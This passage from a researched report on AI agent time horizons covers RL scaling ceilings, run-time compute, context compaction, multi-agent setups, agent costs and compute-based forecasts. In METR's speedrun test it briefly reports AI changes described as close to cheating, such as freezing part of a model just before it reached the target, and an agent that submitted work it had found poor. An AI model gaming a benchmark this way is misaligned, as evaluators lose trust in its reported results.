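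Different recipes had different ceilings. RL uses one copy of the model to write the attempts and another to learn from them, and small rounding differences between the two disturb training. When Khatri and colleagues made the final layer's calculations more precise, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Changing the formula that converts scores into adjustments to the model also raised it considerably. Other changes that people expected to raise the ceiling, such as choosing the order of the problems, mainly helped the model reach it sooner. Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings and would do worse in longer ones.

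This looks a lot like the succession view on a small scale, since each recipe levels off and an inexpensive change to the recipe raises the level. The best ceiling was only 61%, so the curves don't flatten just because scores can't exceed 100%. But each curve describes one model repeatedly practising a fixed set of problems. A company that keeps adding new environments might reach the same ceiling much later, or not at all. The forecasts may also be less reliable outside maths. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves and found that the curves' accuracy later in training varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

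Khatri and colleagues also scaled up RL in four ways. Using a larger model had the greatest effect, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which now covers their work. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute, so the returns to RL depend heavily on the starting model.

### How pre-training changes the returns

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured that dependence in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games people played online, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally applied RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a point only if all its moves matched the solution. They tried 36 combinations of pre-training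 and RL.

Over the range tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly constant amount to the score, as in OpenAI's charts. Models that had learned to predict human games more accurately scored higher after the same amount of RL (a rank correlation of up to 0.99). Models trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL (a correlation of 0.84). Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a billion-parameter language model on maths, starting RL from 14 different points in its pre-training. The pattern also seems to hold for a working coding agent. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that improving Cursor's model in pre-training led to better results from RL.

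This weakens Ord's extrapolation. His 10,000-fold figure depends on a fixed slope, but better pre-training makes the slope steeper, and pre-training is improving again. Because the slope depends on pre-training, RL also can't replace pre-training for long. A company that puts all its new compute into RL gives up the steeper slope that a better base model would bring.

The best division of compute changes with the budget. For the smallest chess model, Shen and colleagues found that the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. When they also chose the model's size using their fitted formula, the share rose from about 20% to 28%. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a mathematical treatment of a much simpler learning system, gives pre-training the largest share and finds that the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then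 falls. If something similar holds for the largest models, the fast growth of RL should end well before it takes all the compute. In the table above, RL passes 30% after less than eight months. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger than these chess models, so 30% is only a rough guide.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) adds that total RL compute is an incomplete measure. A developer can spend the same budget on a larger model, more attempts, more updates or a better scorer, and a larger model leaves less for the rest. Two companies that both increase RL compute tenfold may therefore get quite different results.

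### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to produce good solutions it could already produce. If RL only does the latter, its gains are limited to what the model learned in pre-training, and the case for spending more on it is weaker.

The usual test compares pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, with pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and RL raises this to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but in 64 attempts at each problem the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only one. Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025. Given enough attempts, base models matched or beat their RL-trained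 versions, which suggested that RL mostly sharpens existing abilities.

Later experiments found that RL can either lower or raise pass@1024. In most of the comparisons by Cheng and colleagues, RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in maths. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model very rarely solved, RL raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, whether pass@1024 rose or fell depended on whether the model was trained on maths alone or on maths and code.

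Cheng and colleagues also compared how the models solved 240 problems before and after RL. The average number of different strategies a model used per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which looks like sharpening. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same problem. In one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while after RL it used a faster search in 11 of 16 attempts. This doesn't prove that RL invented these strategies, because some may have been too rare to appear in the base model's 16 attempts.

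In chess, Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability a model assigned to every legal move, so they didn't have to wait for a strategy to appear in its sampled answers. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On harder ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that were already likely. Pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, barely improved in the larger models, and more pre-training often raised it more than the same compute spent on RL.

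Whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only sharpens existing ones matters less for agents than the debate suggests. A user who hands over a long task wants it done on the first attempt, so raising the chance of success from 5% to 90% is very useful even if the base model already had the ability. That gain counts in full toward METR's horizon. But sharpening has a limit, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Beyond that point, completing longer tasks requires solutions that the base model almost never produces.

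RL improved the chess models' individual choices much faster than it improved their planning, a weakness that bears directly on long tasks. After RL, the models considered more candidate moves at each point and judged them better, but they hardly looked further ahead and still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. However, a chess puzzle is very different from a week of software work, and agents can test their work as they go, which these models couldn't do.

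## Longer reasoning, memory and many agents, and what they cost

A company can also get agents to complete longer tasks without further training. It can let the model use more computation on each task, help it keep track of earlier work, or divide the work among several agents. These techniques are quick to adopt, but they add to the cost of every task. Part of the growth in task length may therefore come from spending more on each task.

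### More computation per task

Extra run-time compute lets a model reason longer before each action or take more actions. Reasoning longer before an action seems to stop helping fairly early. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions, reportedly peaks at about 16,000 tokens of reasoning per reply. Taking more actions keeps helping for much longer, because the agent can test its work and try another approach.

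The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, measured this while holding the model fixed (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). It ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. It capped each attempt at between 5 and 30 million tokens and recorded when the model first got the answer right, so it could calculate the score at every smaller budget. The starting budget in the table is the most that published evaluations typically allow. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the budgets did not all rise by the same factor.

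| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tokens per attempt | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | very hard maths | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 12 |
| HLE | expert questions | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | command-line work | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | repairing real software | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

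Gains had clearly flattened on HealthBench and had nearly flattened on SWE-Bench Pro. TerminalBench looks flat only because its budget rose by just over a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

Larger token budgets also lengthen time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the best 80% horizon on its cybersecurity tasks about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. The horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so the increase was equivalent to about 13 months of progress at that rate. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the suite takes people 12 hours. In an earlier analysis, AISI couldn't calculate a horizon without the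 2.5-million-token limit because models succeeded too often.

In software, however, METR (2026) found in February that raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its preliminary time horizon. This is compatible with AISI's result, because METR's starting budget was more than three times as large. AISI also found that software scores rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. So for models from late 2025, most of the gain in software probably came by about 10 million tokens.

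But that point may be moving. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, its trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In an Epoch AI test that asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not.

Using more resources on each attempt does not explain all the progress between models. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models under the same limits and found that later ones solved more tasks on every benchmark they analysed. They also did so more reliably on all of them except HealthBench. On four of the six benchmarks in this comparison, which included a set of cybersecurity tasks, the later models used fewer tokens on the tasks they solved.

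### Repeated attempts and choosing among them

A token budget can also be split among several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on HLE from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent works in a computer environment that keeps its changes, the gain was only three to six points. It appeared only near the largest budgets, because with smaller budgets the short attempts ended before the agent had got far enough. The three newest models did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt.

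These scores assume there is a way to recognise the correct attempt. Software tests can often do this, but a person may have to read ten reports to find the sound one. McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit several answers within one attempt. Resubmitting added 25 points on HLE when a scorer marked each answer right or wrong, and 9 points without that feedback. Even the 9-point gain counts the best answer submitted, whether or not the model could identify it. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that another model could pick out many of the best answers on some benchmarks.

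Resubmission also soon stopped helping much in some fields. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, three or four submissions brought 90% of the gain, and most unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer. This fits the earlier finding that a model usually either can or can't do a particular task.

### Summaries and notes

When an agent's history nears the limit of what its model can read, context compaction replaces the history with a summary. In the usual form, which *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, the agent also keeps an exact copy of the last few steps.

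Compaction also saves tokens, because an agent normally rereads its history before every action. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens. Rereading a history of that length would alone use up a 10-million-token budget in about 77 actions. With a history of 20,000 tokens, the same budget would last for 500 actions.

It is harder to tell how much compaction lengthens the tasks agents can complete, because McFadyen and colleagues used it in every run and can't separate its effect from that of the larger budgets. *CompactionRL* reports that an agent's success depends on the quality of the summaries, which are difficult to improve through RL. *RECAP* (2026) explains that a single pass or fail at the end is the reward for every action and summary. A bad summary may do no harm until many actions later, after the model has already condensed it into another summary.

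*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes a way to check a summary before the final result is known. After the model writes the summary, the method searches the original history for support for each entry and deletes entries that have none. The paper's survey of 29 compaction prompts found that most ask for decisions and next steps. A model asked for decisions may well list some it never made, and the agent will then treat them as settled. Deleting unsupported entries cannot restore a fact that the summary left out, though.

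Notes in files can fill that gap, but only if the agent knows which details will matter and remembers that it saved them.

METR's February study tests notes indirectly, by comparing whole scaffolds. Using Opus 4.5, METR compared ReAct, its simplest scaffold, with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding scaffold, which prompts agents to keep to-do lists on long tasks and lets them start helper agents. The two performed almost equally, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of METR's statistical resamples. Using GPT-5, METR compared Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, with Triframe, a METR scaffold in which several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. Codex was ahead in only 14.5% of resamples, but that difference isn't significant either.

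This is fairly good evidence that a polished scaffold does not by itself give a model a much longer horizon, at least on METR's tasks. Planning even did harm in one run, where Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan in Claude Code, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. But people usually check in on the model when they use the commercial scaffolds, and METR's versions of them had some flaws. METR could also have missed small gains because its confidence intervals are wide.

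### Dividing a job among agents

Several agents can read more than a single agent can, work in parallel and check one another's work. But they also have to share what they find, which takes tokens and loses detail. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a loss: a message can't contain more information about a problem than the text it was based on, and will usually contain less. In experiments with three model families, single agents matched or beat groups with the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require linking several facts.

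*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 configurations, using the same tools and instructions and roughly the same compute. In independent groups, the agents worked alone and the software combined their results. Centralised groups had a coordinator, agents in decentralised groups talked directly to one another, and hybrid groups combined the two. The percentages below are changes relative to the single agent's score.

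| Task | Best group | Worst reported group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% (centralised) | |
| Searching the web | +9.2% (decentralised) | |
| Office work | +5.6% (decentralised) | |
| Command-line work | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in a game | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all tasks and groups, the change was −0.3%. Financial analysis benefited because one agent could study the news, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. In the planning game, each step depended on the one before, so dividing the work mostly hindered the agents. Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds generally, groups will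 help less as models improve.

This is discouraging for task length as METR defines it, because a job that splits neatly into independent parts does not count as one long task. But the study's budgets were tiny by current standards, averaging about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial according to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026). Kim and colleagues also matched this average without enforcing a limit on each trial, so the comparison was less tightly controlled than it sounds. A group of agents that works for days with hundreds of millions of tokens might do better, particularly if a single agent's history would grow too long to manage.

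### Two large projects

The best-documented project on that scale is the port of Bun, a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days and about 50 agent workflows. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, describes it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) and discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

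Sumner directed the project closely. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he barred slow commands, including Rust's build tool, and split the job into four parts when progress lagged. Sixteen copies of Claude worked on each part. Together they rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, and two adversarial AI reviews checked each change. None of the new code compiled at first, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

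The new version shipped in Claude Code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the names of 563 of its Rust files in the copy of Claude Code on his computer. But a port is unusually well suited to agents, because the old program fully specifies what the new one should do, the files divide easily among agents, and the compiler catches many mistakes automatically. We also can't tell from a single success how often such projects fail.

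Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 carried out a larger project, running more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to build an operating system. An operating system is also well suited to automatic checks, which can test whether it starts and runs programs. But we can't tell from the number of agents and days how long the work would take a person, or how much people steered it. Both projects show that agents can do very large jobs under good conditions, but neither measures a time horizon.

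### What an hour of agent work costs

If longer horizons require ever more spending, agents could become less competitive with people even as they improve. Ord examined this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours that task takes a person. The hourly cost rises only if task costs grow faster than horizons, so it stays the same if both triple in a year.

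Ord asked METR what its tests cost. METR replied that its spending would be misleading, because it keeps running a model until the results stop improving and doesn't mind overshooting. Ord therefore used a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 evaluation, which plots each model's horizon against the money spent per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so a constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, he found the lowest hourly cost whose line touches the model's curve. The point where they touch is the model's "sweet spot", beyond which a 10% longer task costs more than 10% extra. He put the start of the plateau where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the task by only 1%.

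At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, while a software engineer cost about $120. Near the limits of the models' abilities, the cost rose to $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the total rose from about $10 to $240 for a task less than three times as long. An agent also fails half the time at its horizon, so each two-hour success with GPT-5 cost about $480 on average, twice the price of the engineer.

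Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and Ord concluded that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable increases in run-time compute. He called the evidence moderate, which seems a little generous because the chart covers only a few models, he did not plot hourly cost against release date, and METR had estimated some of OpenAI's prices from those of an older model. Ord suspected that these estimates made OpenAI's models look several times too expensive.

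More recent prices look much lower. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes AISI's figure of roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run of Opus 4.5 or 4.6 on a simulated network attack. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the exercise, which would cost $2,400 at Ord's rate for an engineer. But neither model finished it, so the $85 covered only part of the work.

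AISI has also studied how the number of tokens an agent needs grows with task length, using the cheapest successful attempt at each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. It reports a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If this means that token use grows no faster than task length, long tasks need no more tokens per hour of human work than short ones. But AISI also gives examples in which a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Going from a minute to an hour would then take about 1,000 times the tokens for 60 times the work, an exponent of about 1.7. The cost of long tasks per hour of human work depends heavily on which exponent is right, and AISI says its full analysis is forthcoming.

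### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed comparing the costs of agents and people directly. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person is better value above it. Unlike a time horizon, this measure includes the cost of experiments and counts partial progress.

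METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model to estimate the work behind each record. METR concluded that a further 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

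METR then had six AI models start from record 78. Each had 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 over five days to cover both AI use and experiments. METR later retested the resulting programs, because training times vary between runs and a lucky measurement can look like progress.

| Model | Speed-up after retesting | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
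| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

The other two models, including GPT-5.2, also made real progress, and the lowest horizon among the four successful models was $600. At $2,500 per 1%, Opus 4.8's $3,300 horizon means it had achieved a speed-up of about 1.3% by then. The rest of its budget added only about 0.2 points, while a person with $10,000 would be expected to achieve about 4%.

METR explains this pattern by comparing it to apple-picking. An agent can reach only some of the apples. It picks those cheaply and then finds few others, so running it again would not double the harvest. The contest's maintainer judged about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's good enough to merge. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some were close to cheating, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached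 the target.

The dollar amounts depend greatly on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% speed-up costs people $1,000, the horizons fall to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. The true cost may well be above $2,500, because METR did not count about 500 further hours that one contributor spent thinking about and discussing ideas. METR's setup was also wasteful, with experiments taking 70–90% of most budgets, but METR doubts a cheaper setup would have raised the best speed-up much.

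The test covers only one narrow problem and agents working without people, but it suggests that agents of early and mid-2026 could quickly make easy improvements to well-optimised software but could not keep improving it. The two oldest models achieved nothing, so a year of progress made a clear difference.

### Falling prices and a moving frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At AISI's prices, the 100-million-token run that costs $85 with Opus would cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models may accomplish less with the same tokens. Companies also advertise better value from frontier models. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, Anthropic claims that Opus 5, which METR did not test, doubles Opus 4.8's score on one benchmark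 at a lower cost per task. Anthropic also says that Opus 5 reaches similar performance with 26% fewer steps on average.

Frontier models can stay expensive even as the price of a given capability falls. Suppose an agent costs three times as much as a person when it first reaches a new horizon, and the cost then falls fivefold a year. The agent would match the human price after about eight months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the longest task worth giving to an agent would be about a fifth as long as the longest it could do, but both lengths would grow at the same rate.

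The affordable horizon grows more slowly than the one METR measures only if tasks at each year's new horizon initially cost more, relative to human labor, than tasks at the previous year's horizon initially did. If that initial cost rose from three times the human price to nine times a year later, and kept tripling each year, the affordable horizon would double about every six months instead of every 3.6 months. METR's chart would still show the faster growth, because METR measures what models can do with a generous budget.

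## Whether compute and research effort can keep up

Developers bought far more chips while they were introducing new techniques. Larger training runs would have lengthened the tasks agents can complete even without those techniques, and researchers needed a lot of compute to find and test them. If compute caused most of the growth in task length, a good supply of ideas won't sustain it once companies can't expand their compute as fast.

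### A model that ties the horizon to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work this out with two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

An algorithm that makes training twice as efficient doubles A, which lengthens the horizon as much as doubling C would. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

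dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Because β is above zero, the same amount of experimenting brings smaller percentage gains as A rises. Algorithms can therefore improve at a steady percentage rate only if E keeps growing. In the long run, A's percentage growth rate is then λ/β times that of E.

If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the growth rate of the horizon is

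g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues reason that γ must be constant, because both compute and the horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's, including the part that comes from better algorithms.

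Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 a year, and ln 3.3 / ln 5 is 0.74, so the horizon rises as compute to the power 0.74. A four-month doubling time multiplies it by 8, which gives a power of 1.29 if compute is the only cause. With those powers fixed, slower compute growth has these effects:

| Compute growth per year | Doubling time, power 0.74 | Doubling time, power 1.29 |
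|---|---|---|
| 5× | 7 months | 4 months |
| 3× | 10 months | 6 months |
| 2.2× (half the growth rate) | 14 months | 8 months |
| 2× | 16 months | 9 months |

The last column could be too pessimistic. If task length still scales as compute to the power of 0.74, and the rest of the faster growth comes from techniques that need no extra compute, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from four months to only about five and a half.

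Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. They estimated horizons from benchmark scores and, for Llama, also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. On logarithmic scales, horizons plotted against training compute lay close to straight lines with a common slope over about four orders of magnitude (R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after correcting for how the developers balanced model size and data). The slope gives a γ of about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the training compute.

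That is far less than the 90-fold increase that Fogelson and colleagues estimated is needed to halve the error rate, which should also double the horizon if failures are independent. The Llama and Qwen models are well below the frontier, so they may be a poor guide to it. The points also levelled off slightly at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

The model also does not account for AI speeding up research. Neither human nor AI labour appears in the equation for A, so a company with a million AI researchers would still have to wait for the same experiments. The model therefore excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI ever faster without more chips. Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but this variant still omits AI researchers.

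### The forecast and its delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their dates on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–30 rate after 2030, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep rising at its historical pace. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

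In the main forecast, the horizon reaches one month at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. It reaches one month at 80% reliability seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the growth towards them happens before the slowdown. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by only two years in the main forecast, but by seven years if γ declines as compute grows, as the levelling-off in the open models might suggest.

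These dates already look too late, because the forecast starts from the old seven-month doubling time and METR's November update puts it at 3.6 months. At that pace, the time horizon would grow from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in May 2026 to a 167-hour working month in about a year, before OpenAI's projected slowdown starts. It would reach a 2,000-hour working year around the middle of 2028. A compute slowdown in 2028 would then mostly delay horizons longer than a working year.

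The faster pace is also hard to reconcile with the model, which derives the proportional link from steady growth in both quantities. Horizon growth has sped up, but there is little sign that growth in training compute has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a June review, still gives steady growth of about fourfold a year for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Whitfill and colleagues' measure of compute also includes experiments, which outsiders can't observe well. Faster growth there might explain some of the acceleration, but new techniques are the more obvious explanation.

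### How much of the growth came from techniques

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that algorithmic progress accounts for 46% of horizon growth, with a range of 31% to 71%. Algorithmic progress here means any improvement, including better data, that gives the same ability for less training compute, so it covers most of the techniques under debate.

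The 46% comes from Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. The natural logarithm of the unrounded estimate is about 1.27. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, which has a logarithm of 1.50. Algorithms therefore supplied 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50), or 46%, of the combined growth. The range reflects only the uncertainty in the estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

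Tadepalli gets similar results from two other sources, an index that combines many benchmarks (52%) and an older estimate of pre-training progress (40%). In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli informally estimates 55%. Most of these calculations divide by nearly the same figure for compute growth, which makes their agreement a little less reassuring.

The share also depends on γ, since Whitfill and colleagues credit algorithms with whatever growth compute doesn't explain:

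share = 1 − γ × (growth of compute) / (growth of the horizon)

If doubling the horizon takes 90 times the compute instead of 4.6 times, γ falls to 0.15, and techniques account for about 80% of the growth at a seven-month doubling time. If γ stays at 0.45 but the doubling time is 3.6 months, their share is about 70%, and algorithms must be getting roughly 35 times as efficient every year. So 46% is a reasonable estimate of their share for the years up to 2025 but probably too low for the recent pace. The model doesn't include run-time compute, so some of the growth it attributes to better algorithms comes from extra run-time compute.

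The 46% of growth attributed to algorithms also depends on continued growth in compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if companies stopped adding chips, the growth rate of algorithms would gradually fall towards zero.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much less training compute a later model needs to match an earlier one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, does this for models released between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, places models that took different tests on a common scale. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead examines the cost of running models, after removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition.

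Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives Ho's best guess. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, for how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

| Source | Kind of efficiency | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
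| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *The Price of Progress* | running models | 3× | |
| Whitfill and colleagues | training, judged by time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | catching up with existing models | 16× to 60× | |

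The MIRI estimate is the least relevant to the longest tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that it depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match them with less compute without a major advance at the frontier.

Ho acknowledges weaknesses in all these estimates. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, and few benchmarks last long enough to compare models many years apart. His 2024 estimate assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. The estimates also mostly miss progress in RL and other later training, because developers publish little about it. Ho still thinks several-fold yearly progress is likely, since quite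 different methods all support this conclusion.

He also asks how algorithms could have improved so much. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, and tenfold yearly progress would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho's main explanation is better data, including text written by other models. In one early case, a small model trained to imitate a larger one kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Imitation helps developers catch up with less compute, but it can't by itself produce the first model to complete longer tasks, because somebody has to train the larger model first.

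### Gains that appear only at scale

His other explanation is that some techniques save more compute the more compute a developer uses. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by retraining small language models with older components and measuring the compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Most of the changes they tested saved less than half of the compute, and together they gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 22-fold, so measuring techniques one at a time can exaggerate their combined effect.

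They then compared two designs across a range of sizes. The Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, replaced an older design called the LSTM. On an easy target the Transformer needed about one eighth of the compute, and on a harder target about one twenty-ninth. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the larger training runs of 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
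|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total gain came from the two changes whose benefits grow with compute. A small laboratory would have seen perhaps a 20-fold gain over the same years. The apparently steady progress from new techniques may therefore have come largely from one technique, introduced in 2017, whose benefits kept growing because companies kept scaling it up.

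Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress also depend on which architecture is used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, need about half the compute of ordinary Transformers at any size. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models therefore shows no progress after the initial doubling when compared with ordinary Transformers, but improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, even though nothing new was invented during the series.

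*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an appendix with an extreme version of this dependence, in which capability is compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality above the level of compute adds nothing. If compute is fixed at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect unless compute also increases.

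It is unclear how far this applies to today's agents. Gundlach and colleagues ran their LSTM comparison at small scales and extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude. They ran no experiments on better data and left out RL, long reasoning and scaffolds, which have probably contributed most to longer tasks since 2024. Ho points out that models improved in the year before his newsletter with little growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. But RL and long reasoning probably still depend partly on scale, since RL works better on a stronger base model and long reasoning probably wasn't worth using until models were fairly large.

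If γ, the exponent relating task horizon to training compute, is 0.45 and compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, compute alone doubles the horizon about once a year. A 3.6-month doubling time requires 3.3 doublings a year. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models were worth about ten times as much training compute, which would give one and a half doublings of the horizon. To make up the difference, new techniques would have to supply another gain of that size roughly every eight months. If compute stopped growing, they would need to do so every five or six months, even if their benefits didn't depend on scale.

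### The precedent of Moore's law

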